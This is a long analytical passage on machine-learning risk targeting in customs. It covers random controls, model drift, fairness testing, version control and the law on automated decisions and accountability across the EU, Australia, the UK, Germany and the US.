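These results come from simulations, and the data limit them in two ways. The researchers treated the recorded outcomes as correct, although inspectors may miss fraud or take bribes to ignore it, as in Madagascar. The importers had also filed their declarations expecting an examination. If customs opened only one item in ten, more importers might cheat, or they might cheat differently.

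In 2015, Australian biosecurity staff in Sydney screened all 3,361 passengers who arrived on one regular flight over two months and found undeclared food, plants or similar material on 6.5% of them. Using these records, Lane, Gao and colleagues (2018) found in *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* that statistical profiles were up to 50% more efficient than officers' own selection. They still recommended screening some passengers whom the profiles rated low-risk, to detect changes in that group's risk, update the model without bias, and perhaps deter people who expected to walk through. Their test did not include such checks, so they have no estimate of how many finds an airport would give up by making them.

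For some plant imports, including cashews and raisins, Australia adjusts how often it inspects based on recent results. Under plans of this kind, inspectors check every consignment until a set number in a row have passed, then check only a fixed fraction, and return to full checks if failures recur. Inspectors made 59 detections in 4,623 inspections of cashews, about one in 78. Importers with long clean records are inspected less often, but inspections never stop, whereas the furniture lane had no minimum inspection rate.

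### Where to put random controls

The new Customs Code defines random controls in Article 5(31) as controls "based on principles of random sampling with regard to a population of interest", so an officer who picks a container on a whim is not carrying out a random control. Article 55 includes random controls among the methods of identifying risk, and Article 63 lets customs carry them out whenever it considers them necessary, but neither article sets a minimum number. Article 60 requires customs to record control results in the EU Customs Data Hub, whether it selected the goods by risk or at random. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point*, the hub should be ready for online sales in July 2028 and for all other trade by 2031.

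The choice of "population of interest" affects how long it takes to collect enough controls. The port that receives 10,000 containers a day and reserves ten of its 200 daily examinations for random controls could draw those ten from all arrivals. A lane with 1% of the traffic would then get about one control every ten days, and 149 controls would take about four years. If managers used all ten on that lane, they would need 15 days. Working through 50 lanes in turn would take about two years, by which time the first results would be out of date. Managers will probably have to group similar lanes and start with those where a missed breach does the most harm.

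Random controls work much better for common offences than for rare ones. If one container in 1,000 carries drugs, customs needs nearly 3,000 random controls for a 95% chance of finding at least one load, which would take ten months at ten controls a day. For drugs, planted test cases and criminal intelligence will reveal more about what the model misses.

The loss in detections is modest. In the earlier example, 3.9% of flagged containers held contraband, against 0.1% of all containers. If the port moves ten examinations a day from flagged containers to random ones, it misses at most about two more loads every five days, out of the roughly 39 it would have found. The true loss is probably smaller, since managers would drop the flagged containers with the lowest scores.

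A port can also give every container some chance of examination and raise that chance with the score. Revelas and colleagues' method makes the chance proportional to the score, so a container scored at 40% is 100 times as likely to be opened as one scored at 0.4%. *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) derives a flatter rule for finding a single hidden item. If an inspector picks item i with probability q each time, finding it takes 1/q picks on average. The expected number of picks for the whole search is therefore the sum of p/q over all items, where p is each item's risk. That sum is smallest when q is proportional to the square root of p, which makes the container scored at 40% only ten times as likely to be opened as the one scored at 0.4%.

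The square-root rule assumes that exactly one guilty item exists, that the risks are known, and that the inspector may pick the same item twice. An inspector who can rank every item and work down the list does better by starting with the riskiest. For a port, the rule is more useful as a guide to spreading the random part of its examinations. Whatever rule it uses, the agency has to store each container's chance of selection, because the data team needs it to estimate how much fraud the model misses. In that estimate, a breach found in a container with a one-in-1,000 chance of selection represents about 1,000 similar containers.

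### Drift and smugglers who adapt

Drift is the loss of a model's accuracy as trade patterns or smugglers' behaviour change. Researchers distinguish between virtual drift, a change in the mix of cases, and real drift, a change in the risk that the same features indicate. If furniture starts arriving from Vietnam instead of China, the mix has changed. If smugglers start hiding cigarettes in furniture from an established supplier, the declarations look the same as before but the shipments are now riskier.

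*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of 15 detection methods, describes the most common approach, which is to monitor a model's performance and raise an alarm when it falls. In customs, this approach can miss shifts in fraud because officers can measure performance only on the shipments they examine. If fraud moves to lanes the model doesn't flag, the hit rate on flagged containers may not fall.

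ADAPT also compares new declarations with those of the previous four weeks, a check that requires no examinations. Its drift score, which ranges from 0 to 1, stayed around 0.3 in country T, and the higher it rose, the worse the model without exploration did. But country N ended with a score of about 0.2, the same as country C after 2018, and only C benefited from exploration. The score is therefore a reason to investigate but a poor basis for changing the examination plan automatically. It also misses the cigarettes in the furniture, because nothing on the declaration has changed.

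Smugglers add to drift on purpose. They can send clean containers through several lanes, note where customs opens them, and then smuggle through the other lanes. They can also build a good record as an importer before sending the first illegal load, and a continuously updated model would lower their risk score sooner. *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* reports a test with simulated fraudsters who changed their behaviour to avoid detection. A model that investigated some transactions in order to learn from them beat models that didn't keep learning, especially under drift.

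Random controls make customs harder to predict, but ten among 10,000 containers give a smuggler a one-in-1,000 risk of inspection, which will deter hardly anybody. They help against smugglers mostly by showing officers where the traffic has moved. To deter people, an agency would need many more random controls, or would have to concentrate them on one lane for a few unannounced days.

### Proxies for origin and size

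A model can treat a group of traders unfairly even if no variable identifies the group. Kim and colleagues built risk indicators from the past violations of importers, brokers, tariff codes and countries of origin. An importer above the 90th percentile for past fraud rate got a 1, and every other importer got a 0. A firm can cross that threshold if other firms' records improve, even when its own record stays the same. A small firm with one find in four examinations has a 25% fraud rate, far above what a large firm with the same habits would show after 400 examinations.

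Removing the country of origin from the model would be a poor solution. Customs has lawful reasons to use it, since duties and sanctions depend on origin, and the model could still infer most of it from the shipping route, the port of loading and the supplier's address. A product's origin doesn't directly indicate a person's ethnicity, but the two can overlap when an immigrant-owned shop imports food from the owner's home country, or a family receives parcels from relatives.

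The overlap is closer for travellers. In the Sydney data, age, occupation and the reason for the visit predicted undeclared material much better than citizenship. But occupation affected the prediction differently for citizens of one country than for those of two others, so a variable that looks neutral can have different effects depending on nationality.

The inputs can't show whether the model treats groups of traders fairly, so the agency has to test the results. It already knows what share of each group's shipments the model flags. Suppose the model flags 6% of small traders' shipments and 2% of large traders'. Random controls can then show whether small traders break the rules more often. If 2% of shipments in both groups break the rules, the model burdens small traders without cause. Telling a 2% breach rate from a 6% one takes nearly 400 random controls in each group, so an agency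 can run this test for a few broad categories, such as trader size and region of origin, but not for every country.

### Versions, logs and stop conditions

All of these tests require a model that doesn't change during testing. The data team should therefore freeze and number each version, and use it until someone approves a successor. If the importers' risk indicators change every night, the scores will change too, even if the model's weights are frozen. The agency has to freeze the indicator tables as well, or store each day's copy.

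Before a new version goes live, the data team can run it beside the current one on the same arrivals and list the shipments on which they disagree. The team should also compare both versions on recent random controls that neither has trained on. In their simulations, Kim and colleagues checked each new model on the latest four weeks of inspection results, as a busy agency might. But if the old version selected most of the inspected goods, this check won't show what both versions miss. A manager outside the data team should then approve the change, record the reason and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

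An importer may complain about a hold a year later. To explain the hold, the agency needs to reproduce the score, so it has to keep the model's version number, the declaration as it then stood, that day's risk indicators and threshold, and the reason for selection. If the software picked the container at random, the log should show that too, or an officer may later invent a suspicion to explain the hold. Article 45 of the new Customs Code limits how long the Data Hub may store personal data, normally to ten years at most, so scores that involve sole traders or private buyers won't remain reproducible forever.

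Many customs services aren't ready to oversee a model that learns from its own inspections. Jo (2026), drawing on experience managing the World Customs Organization's data-analysis project, writes in *Data Governance as the Foundation for AI in Customs* that many want to adopt models before setting up the rules and responsibilities for their data.

A learning model also needs its own stop conditions. Managers can stop the learning and return to the last approved version without switching off scoring. Suppose random controls normally find breaches in 1% of unflagged shipments. Customs would then expect three breaches in 300 controls, and would find eight or more by chance only about 1% of the time. Finding eight could therefore trigger a return to the last approved version and a review. Kim and colleagues' most elaborate system has a similar rule. When the model's recent results fall below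 a set level, the system fills the exploration share with randomly chosen items, in case somebody is deceiving the model.

ADAPT shows why people should set the limits on exploration. It changes its own exploration share each week, so it could reduce random checks to almost nothing during a calm period. An agency could instead use its output as advice and let a manager set the share, with a minimum that the software can't lower.

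### The EU Court on self-learning systems

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with self-learning systems in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), decided on 21 June 2022. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged Belgium's law on airline passenger data, which implements a 2016 EU directive. Airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, which searches police databases for each passenger and compares the data with "pre-determined criteria" to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

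It relied first on the word "pre-determined". It reasoned that criteria fixed in advance can't come from a self-learning system that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that such a system could make the required human review pointless, because its opacity might prevent officers from finding out why the software had picked out a passenger. The passenger might then lose the right to an effective remedy, since nobody could show in court whether the result was discriminatory.

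The Court also required a person to check every match by non-automated means, under clear rules and objective criteria, before the unit passes it on. The reviewer must verify that the match points to someone who may be involved in the relevant crimes, and that the automated processing did not discriminate, even indirectly. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. The units must also document their processing so that others can check whether it was lawful. These requirements matter because at least five in six of the people whom the software identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on review, to be false matches.

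The judgment doesn't clearly rule out machine learning. On a narrow reading, it objects only to systems that can change their criteria "without human intervention or review", so a unit could train a model, have people examine and approve it, and then freeze it. A stricter reading is based on the passage about opacity, which also applies to a frozen model that nobody can explain. The narrow reading fits the Court's wording better, but under either reading, approval by a manager who can't tell why the model picks people would not be enough.

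The EU's AI Act takes a more permissive approach to high-risk systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so a system could keep learning within those limits without a new assessment. The Act doesn't override the passenger-data directive, so a system that met Article 15 could still be unlawful for screening passengers if it kept learning.

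### Whether the reasoning applies to cargo

The judgment doesn't bind customs services when they score containers, because the Court was interpreting a directive about passengers' data. The new Customs Code doesn't require "pre-determined" criteria for national models. The nearest equivalent is Article 59, which covers common risk criteria for the whole EU. These must describe the risk, name the indicators that customs will use to select goods or firms, and state how long the controls will apply. A model that changed its indicators after every examination would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, but the article doesn't cover models that national services build.

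The argument about human review applies only partly to cargo. A container can't be arrested or questioned, and opening it is a human check that comes before any refusal or penalty. Requiring an officer to review each match before a scan would protect the importer only from the cost of the scan. Review matters more for a long hold, but an officer can't review the match properly if the model has changed since it flagged the container.

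The argument about remedies applies most strongly to cargo. Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives companies as well as individuals the right to an effective remedy to protect their rights under EU law. An importer that appeals against a refusal, and suspects that customs singled out its goods because of their origin, faces the same obstacle as the passenger if nobody can reconstruct the score. A court could therefore expect customs to keep frozen versions of the model and usable logs without extending the whole judgment to cargo.

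Sole traders and private buyers have a better claim to the rest of it, since a model that scores their parcels may process their personal data. The judgment itself protects travellers whom customs selects using airline booking data under the directive. A customs service that uses the same learning software for suitcases and containers would have to stop the software from changing its own criteria for suitcases, and would find it simpler to apply that rule to containers too.

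## Whether the law can recognise a model as a decision-making tool

Freezing a model lets customs show later how it scored a container, but only a law can give the model power over the container. Lawmakers can recognise software in four ways, which people often confuse when they argue about "letting AI decide".

| Form of recognition | Effect on the container of air fresheners | Where it exists |
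|---|---|---|
| Permission to analyse | Software may score the container, and customs decides what to do with it | The EU, the United States and many other places |
| Permission to decide | Software may order the scan or set the duty itself | Australia, the UK for taxes, and Germany within limits |
| Attribution | The law treats the software's output as the act of customs or its officials | Australia, the UK and the EU's future Customs Data Hub |
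| Legal standing | The software holds the power itself, and the importer can sue it | No customs law |

A rule that treats a computer's output as the agency's act establishes whom the importer can appeal against, but it doesn't show that the agency was entitled to hand the task to a computer. Similarly, if an officer who has no power to seize goods takes a container anyway, the importer can challenge the seizure because it is still an act of customs.

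Proposals to give AI systems legal standing have had little support. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the Commission did not take up the idea. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held in *Thaler* that an AI system can't be an inventor under patent law because an inventor must be a natural person. Legal standing would also do little for an importer, since a targeting model can't pay compensation or be dismissed.

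### What the EU's new Code permits

The new Union Customs Code clearly permits customs to use AI for risk analysis. Under Article 38(3)(c) of the text that the Council of the European Union adopted, the Customs Data Hub supports risk analysis, "including through the use of artificial intelligence systems" that comply with the AI Act. Article 5(34) defines risk analysis as data processing that can use AI where relevant. This definition isn't limited to the Hub, so it also covers models that national services build for themselves. They will need that cover for some years, because the Hub becomes mandatory for all importers only on 1 March 2034, according to Mondaq. The 2013 Code, which still governs imports, already requires customs to base most controls on electronic risk analysis.

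Permission for software to decide is harder to find. Under Article 55, the authorities "determine" which goods face checks, mainly on the basis of automated analysis. Article 58 lists taking control decisions among the tasks of national customs authorities. Neither article assigns the choice to software or requires an officer to make it.

Customs could argue for automated selection from three other provisions. Article 38(3)(a) lists customs controls among the work that can be done electronically through the Hub. Article 5(36) lets an automatic process establish that a risk is present. Article 38(4) provides that acts performed through the Hub remain the acts of the authorities "even if they have been automated", which would be pointless if the authorities could automate nothing. This is a persuasive argument for automating the choice of which containers to scan, since no officer could read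 every filing. It doesn't justify automatically refusing or seizing goods, because a finding of risk is not evidence that these particular goods break the rules.

The Code's treatment of silence supports the same distinction. If customs hasn't said within 60 days whether an application for a decision is complete, Article 8 treats the application as accepted for processing. If customs then misses the deadline for deciding, the applicant may treat the silence as a refusal and appeal. Release by lapse of time works similarly. In each case the lawmakers wanted a result without anyone deciding it, so they specified the trigger and the consequence, but they wrote no such rule for refusing a container because of its score.

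Even where automation is lawful, the Code limits how customs can use it. Article 55(4) requires authorities to consider reported breaches of other laws, such as product-safety rules, when they make risk-management decisions. If the model has no data on an importer's past breaches, an authority that simply adopts its ranking has failed to consider something it must. Article 37 reserves control of the Hub's infrastructure, except telecommunications networks, to the Commission or the EU Customs Authority, so a vendor can supply a model but can't run the platform. Article 38(5) allows the Commission to amend the Hub's list of functions, but the EU treaties restrict such amendments to non-essential parts of a law, and a power to refuse goods automatically would be hard to call non-essential.

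Sole traders and private buyers have a further protection. Under Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR, a law can authorise solely automated decisions that significantly affect them only if it also contains suitable safeguards. Article 38(4) of the Customs Code establishes whose act an automated output is but contains no safeguards, so it probably could not authorise such decisions on its own. Customs would have to rely on safeguards elsewhere in the Code, most of which apply only once there is a customs decision.

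### *Euranimi* and the release code

Recital 27 of the Code explains the rule on automated acts by citing an order of the EU's General Court of 7 February 2023, in case T-81/22. Euranimi, an association of European metal importers, had asked the court to annul anti-dumping duties (extra charges on imports sold at unfairly low prices) on cold-rolled stainless steel from India and Indonesia.

Private parties can rarely challenge an EU regulation directly. One exception applies if the regulation concerns them directly and needs no implementing measures, because they would otherwise have to break the law to get before a court. Euranimi relied on the automation of customs declarations to qualify for this exception. Its members filed their declarations, the system accepted them at once, and the members paid the duty they had calculated themselves. Euranimi argued that, since customs officials did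 nothing, there was no national measure for the importers to challenge.

The General Court rejected this argument, and the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Euranimi's appeal in *Euranimi v Commission* (2024). Under the 2013 Code, customs must determine the duty and notify the importer even if it checks nothing. If the duty matches the importer's figure, releasing the goods counts as notification. The release code that the electronic system generates is "a decision of the customs authorities", which an importer can contest in a national court. That court can then ask the Court of Justice whether the duty itself is valid.

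The judgment is strong authority for attribution because it treated a code that no official saw or thought about as a decision of customs. This also supports the argument that release under the new Code is a customs decision. The judgment is weak authority beyond attribution, since the software accepted the importers' own figures and the Court had no reason to consider whether software could reject them. Euranimi had also produced no evidence of how customs had treated its members' goods.

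In a companion judgment of 29 February 2024, about steel from China and Taiwan, the Court of Justice of the European Union described the electronic customs system as the responsibility solely of the national authorities, which made it easy to treat the system's output as theirs. The Commission, however, will develop and run the Hub, so an importer might reasonably ask whether a release code from it is an act of Lithuanian customs or of the Commission. Recital 27 attributes the measure to the national authority, even if that authority's part was limited to electronic communication, "as if the EU Customs data Hub acted on its behalf".

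Recitals explain a law in its preamble, and the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and can't justify a departure from the articles. Recital 27 therefore depends on Article 38(4), which states the binding rule more plainly and without the comparison with an agent. The recital could still matter in a doubtful case. Article 38(4) covers acts that an authority performs using the Hub, so a national authority that did nothing while the Hub released a parcel might deny having performed any act. A court could use the recital to reject that defence, but not to give the Hub a power that no article gives to customs, or to treat the Hub as a legal person because the drafters wrote "as if".

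### Statutes that let software decide

Australia's provision is the broadest. According to the heading of section 126H of the Customs Act 1901, the Comptroller-General, the head of customs, "may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". The programs must operate under the Comptroller-General's control, and the Act attributes their decisions to the Comptroller-General. The section combines permission and attribution, which the EU Code keeps separate. It has no exception for decisions that involve discretion. It predates machine learning in customs, and Parliament presumably had in mind programs that apply written rules. The words "computer programs" do not exclude a trained model, but a court might doubt whether a model that retrains itself overnight is still under the Comptroller-General's control.

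In the UK, section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 lets HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) do anything that one of its officers could do under "an enactment relating to taxation". HMRC may do so "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", and the result has the same effect as an officer's act. Parliament was responding to taxpayers who had argued that notices and penalties issued by computer were void because the law required an officer to issue them. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tax tribunal had accepted that argument about a late-filing penalty. The section applies retrospectively, except where a court or tribunal had ruled against HMRC before 11 March 2020 and that ruling still stood.

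Section 103 probably covers customs duty, since the UK charges import duty under an Act whose title refers to taxation, the Taxation (Cross-border Trade) Act 2018. A computer could therefore assess extra duty on the air fresheners, but the section is a poor basis for detaining or seizing them. Those powers come mainly from the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979, which deals with smuggled drugs and weapons as well as unpaid duty. At ports, they are used mostly by Border Force officials, who work for the Home Office and are designated by the Home Secretary under a separate Act of 2009. Section 103 mentions only HMRC and its officers, so on any natural reading it would not cover a computer-ordered seizure of a suspected drugs shipment by Border Force.

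Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, sets a general rule that an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is discretion over what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to impose a fine. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is room for judgment, which courts will not fully review, over whether the conditions are met.

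This rule doesn't govern customs duty directly, because the Administrative Procedure Act excludes procedures under the Fiscal Code, Germany's general tax law, which treats import duties as taxes. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code instead allows fully automated tax assessments unless there is reason for an official to deal with the individual case. So the test for German customs is whether something about the case needs a person, which is easier to apply to a declaration than a test of whether the rule contains discretion.

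Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code also regulates the tax authorities' risk management systems, subject to EU customs law. A system must pick enough cases at random for officials to examine fully. Officials must also examine the cases the system flags and be able to select cases themselves, and the authority must regularly check whether the system achieves its aims. The new EU Code permits random controls but sets no minimum, so the German tax rule is stricter on this point.

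A computer's decision can be unlawful even if a statute allows computers to make decisions. Australian social security law had a provision similar to section 126H when the Robodebt scheme issued its automated notices. The scheme failed because it spread people's annual income evenly over the year and treated the result as proof of what they had earned each fortnight. In the *Amato* case in 2019, the government conceded that this method could not establish a debt. If a customs model under section 126H raised an importer's duty because similar firms had underpaid, the importer could make the same objection.

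### Powers that the law gives to an officer

Statutes still give many customs powers to an officer and make no provision for computers. Older doctrines in British and Australian courts would make it hard for an agency to argue that a power to decide implies a power to decide by any convenient means.

Someone who receives a power from Parliament normally can't pass it on. The main exception for government departments comes from *Carltona* (1943), in which the English Court of Appeal accepted that officials could take decisions in a minister's name because the minister answered to Parliament for those decisions. An agency could argue that the same reasoning covers its software. But *Carltona* also assumed that the minister would entrust the work to someone suitable, and a judge can ask what an official considered and why. Both safeguards are hard to apply to a model whose reasoning nobody can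 reconstruct.

A decision-maker also may not formally keep a discretion while letting someone else exercise it. In *Lavender* (1970), the English High Court quashed a planning minister's refusal to let a company extract gravel because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The planning minister signed the refusal, but the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An officer who always confirms a model's flag is in a similar position. Agencies can still adopt general policies, and the House of Lords held in *British Oxygen* (1970) that an authority may follow its own rule if it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, a threshold is lawful as long as somebody can consider an importer's unusual circumstances, such as a fire at its supplier's factory.

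These doctrines matter most for seizures, penalties and refusals, where the affected person has a claim to individual consideration. They do little for an importer whose container customs picks for a scan, because customs may examine any container and has no duty to make a reasoned choice beforehand.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian Federal Court case, shows what can happen when no statute covers a computer's output. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office more than a million Australian dollars, including interest. An officer entered details into a template, and the system generated a letter, which went out without the officer checking the finished text. The letter offered to accept a payout of about 839,000 dollars, including interest. Mr Pintarich borrowed the money and paid, but the tax office then maintained that nobody had decided to waive the rest of the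 interest.

Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had never considered waiving the interest, so the letter did not convey a decision, and Mr Pintarich could not hold the tax office to it.

Justice Kerr dissented. He observed that automated systems were already making decisions without human thought, and that the legal idea of a decision had to change accordingly. In his view, whether a decision existed should depend on the circumstances in which the agency communicated it. Otherwise an agency could disown an official letter that a citizen had reasonably acted on, merely by showing that nobody had thought about it. The High Court later declined to hear an appeal.

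The majority's rule stops a faulty template from giving away public money and upholds the principle that officials must actually exercise their powers. But it lets the agency benefit from its own failure to think, and the citizen can't see whether any official considered the matter. Kerr's approach suits customs better, since an importer who receives an electronic release has to be able to send a lorry for the goods. The EU judges reached a similar result in *Euranimi* by treating the release code as a decision. The importers lost that case as a result, whereas Mr Pintarich lost because the majority held that an automatic output was not a decision.

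Where section 126H applies, it avoids the problem by attributing the program's decision to the Comptroller-General. Many Australian laws have no such clause. In 2023, the Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for government automation, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate privacy reform requires agencies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decision that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. This will inform travellers and sole traders, but it won't help companies or change what counts as a decision.

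### Who holds the power in the United States

American customs law gives the customs service and its officers the power to examine and detain. Under section 1499 of title 19 of the US Code, goods that require inspection stay in customs custody until the inspection is over, unless the importer gives a bond. Section 1581 lets "any officer of the customs" board and search vehicles and vessels. The statute defines such officers to include any "agent or other person" whom the law authorises or the Secretary designates. That definition is broad enough to include a foreign police officer, but software is not a person, and nothing in the definition suggests that an agency could designate a model.

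Congress has, however, endorsed using models for advice. The SAFE Port Act of 2006 told the Department of Homeland Security to consider using more complex algorithms in its Automated Targeting System, which assesses the risk of arriving cargo, instead of relying only on periodically updated rules. This permits analysis but does not change the power to detain.

An importer has almost no way to challenge the score itself. Federal courts generally review only final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), that means a step that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences, and a score meets neither condition. *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) adds a presumption that courts will not review an agency's choice not to enforce, so a competitor would also struggle to contest the release of low-scoring goods. The government doesn't need suspicion for a routine border search either,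 and in *Flores-Montano* (2004) the Supreme Court allowed officers to dismantle a car's fuel tank at the border without it.

Detention is different, because the statute sets deadlines. Customs has five working days after the importer presents the goods for examination to release or detain them, and goods it hasn't released by then count as detained. If it makes no final decision on whether the goods may enter within 30 days, the law generally treats that as a decision to exclude them, which the importer can protest and then challenge in the Court of International Trade. Unless customs shows good cause for the delay, the court must grant relief, which can include ordering release. These rules don't apply where another agency, such as the food and drug regulator, decides whether the goods may enter. The EU importer whose container waits twelve days for a scanner has no comparable deadline.

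In a case about a rejected protest, the court decides for itself, on the evidence before it, whether customs was right about the goods. A high score from the model would count for little there, because the question is what the container holds. Reliance on the model matters more if an importer attacks a policy, such as a standing instruction to detain everything the model links to one supplier. Under *State Farm* (1983), an agency has to examine the relevant data and rationally connect the facts to its choice. Customs could probably meet that test with error rates and random controls, but would have trouble if it could offer only the vendor's assurance. In *U.S. Telecom* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that agencies may take outside advice but normally can't hand their decisions to outsiders. An agency that can't assess a vendor's model comes close to handing over its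 decisions.

### Trade rules on choosing shipments

International trade law regulates how governments select shipments for customs controls but does not require a human to make the selection. The risk management rules in Article 7.4 of the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, require members to concentrate customs controls on high-risk consignments and speed up the release of low-risk ones. Members may also choose consignments at random. They must base selection on suitable criteria, and the agreement lists as examples the tariff code, the description of the goods, the country of origin, the country of shipment, the value, the trader's compliance record and the type of transport.

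Country of origin is a standard input to a targeting model, so using it does not by itself make a model unlawful. But World Trade Organization members must avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" and disguised restrictions on trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade also requires equal treatment of members' goods in import formalities. A country whose exports faced five times as many searches could ask for the evidence behind the difference.

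Selective labels would make the model's output unreliable evidence, since a country's goods can look riskier simply because officers examined more of them. A customs service that used this output to defend treating those goods differently would be relying on the result of its own earlier choices. Random checks on goods from that country and from others would be a much better defence, but customs would need to have the results before the dispute began. Only governments can bring such a dispute, so an importer would have to persuade its own government or the exporter's to take it up.

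### Where the rule leaves no discretion

The German rule reflects the common and attractive claim that a model may make a decision when the law leaves no discretion. Three kinds of customs question test this claim.

Tariff classification seems the best case for recognising a model as a decision-making tool, because customs has no discretion. Every product has one correct code under the Harmonized System, the international classification of goods, and customs can't choose another because it seems fairer. But the correct code isn't always easy to compute, because finding it can take judgment. A plug-in air freshener sold with a scented refill might belong with preparations for perfuming rooms or with electric heating appliances, and the answer can depend on which part gives the set its "essential character". A model can also have the wrong facts, because it reads the description in the declaration,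 and false descriptions are what customs is trying to detect.

Automation may still be reasonable here because a wrong code usually costs money that customs can repay. Under Articles 9(7) and 13 of the new EU Code, customs may amend or withdraw a decision that doesn't conform to the law, and the importer can appeal. A model could safely confirm the declared code for standard goods. It should pass the case to an officer when the description is vague, when two codes score almost equally, or when a change would raise the duty or trigger a ban.

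The customs value is normally the price the buyer actually paid, with fixed additions such as some transport costs. Suppose an importer declares 10,000 air fresheners at 2 euros each and a model trained on similar imports predicts 5 euros. At a duty rate of 6.5%, the importer would owe 1,300 euros on the declared value and 3,250 euros on the predicted one. But the model estimates what such goods usually cost, while the customs value normally depends on what this buyer paid, and a low declared price may be either false or a good bargain.

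The WTO's Customs Valuation Agreement prohibits minimum customs values and "arbitrary or fictitious" ones, and in 2009 a WTO panel ruled against Colombia for using indicative prices to value imports. If customs has reason to doubt a declared value, it has to ask the importer for an explanation. If reasonable doubt remains, customs can reject the declared value and work through the agreement's other methods in order, starting with the price of identical goods.

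EU judges have accepted statistics as a reason to doubt a declared price. In *EURO 2004. Hungary* (2016), the Court of Justice allowed customs to reject a price far below the statistical average after the importer failed to supply further proof, although nobody had shown that the invoice was false. A model may therefore raise the doubt, and software could even look up the prices of identical goods. But deciding whether the importer's explanation removes the doubt takes judgment, and an automatic bill for the 1,950 euro difference would skip that step.

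Suspicion of smuggling is the hardest case for a model, at least where the law requires an officer to suspect smuggling before using a power. In *O'Hara* (1996), the House of Lords held that a police officer who arrests someone on reasonable suspicion must personally hold the suspicion, though it can rest on what others have told the officer. In *Hough* (2001), the English Court of Appeal accepted that an entry on the Police National Computer could give an officer reasonable grounds. A customs officer could likewise suspect a container because of its score, if the officer knew what the score meant and how often such scores were right. At the port where 3.9% of flagged containers held contraband, a flag by itself would be weak support for an arrest.

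Choosing whom to examine involves more discretion than any of these, since customs may open any container for almost any lawful reason or at random. By the claim's reasoning, it should be the last task given to a model, yet EU law tells authorities to base it primarily on automated analysis, and US and trade law also favour automated or risk-based selection. German administrative law avoids the contradiction by applying section 35a only to administrative acts, which settle somebody's legal position, and an internal choice of what to inspect normally isn't one. In practice, whether a model's output is enough depends less on the amount of discretion than on what the output has to establish. Customs needs only a sensible order of priority to send a container to the scanner, and a model can supply that. But to refuse the goods, raise the duty or seize the container, customs has to establish something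 about that particular shipment, which a prediction drawn from other shipments can't do by itself.

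## Who answers for a wrong flag or a missed shipment

A prediction based on other shipments will sometimes be wrong about a particular one. Attribution rules determine whose act the software's output counts as. But an importer whose fruit rotted during a hold will also want an explanation, someone to blame and compensation, and each of these depends on a different concept.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A customs director who answers to a parliamentary committee is accountable in this sense, but publishing an annual report that nobody can question is not enough. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* also distinguishes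 accountability as a virtue, meaning a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can hold an actor to account. An agency that calls its use of AI "accountable" may be claiming only the virtue. An outsider can check for the mechanism by asking which forum the agency answers to.

Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, which depends on what a person knew and could control. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it can fall on someone who doesn't deserve blame. An employer often has to pay for an employee's carelessness, and an importer owes the correct duty even after an honest filing mistake. An officer may therefore have to explain a hold while the agency pays for it and a manager deserves the blame.

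### How blame gets lost or misplaced

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a government's decision, it can be hard to say that any of them is responsible for the outcome. Customs targeting has this problem. The data team can say that it only produced a score, the manager that an officer reviewed each flag, and the officer that the software flagged the shipment. One objection to these defenses is that blame doesn't shrink as more people contribute. Thompson argued that officials can be personally responsible for what they contributed, even if the outcome needed others too. Much of the difficulty is then in establishing who did what, and a log of who set the threshold, who approved the model and who confirmed the flag would remove a good part of it.

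The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, and nobody can fully predict what a machine will do once it changes its own rules through experience. On this view, if a model that retrains itself every night flags a harmless load, it may be unfair to blame anyone. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, replied in 2015 that whether this gap opens depends on human choices about how to design and use the technology. Her reply is persuasive in customs, where managers can freeze a model, test it and refuse to install the next version. If they let it change unsupervised, they are responsible for taking that risk, even though they couldn't foresee the particular mistake.

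In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the operator takes the blame and protects the technology and its makers, despite having had little control. Her cases included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. An officer who confirms 840 flags in a shift, and whose name is on each of them, is at risk of being blamed in the same way.

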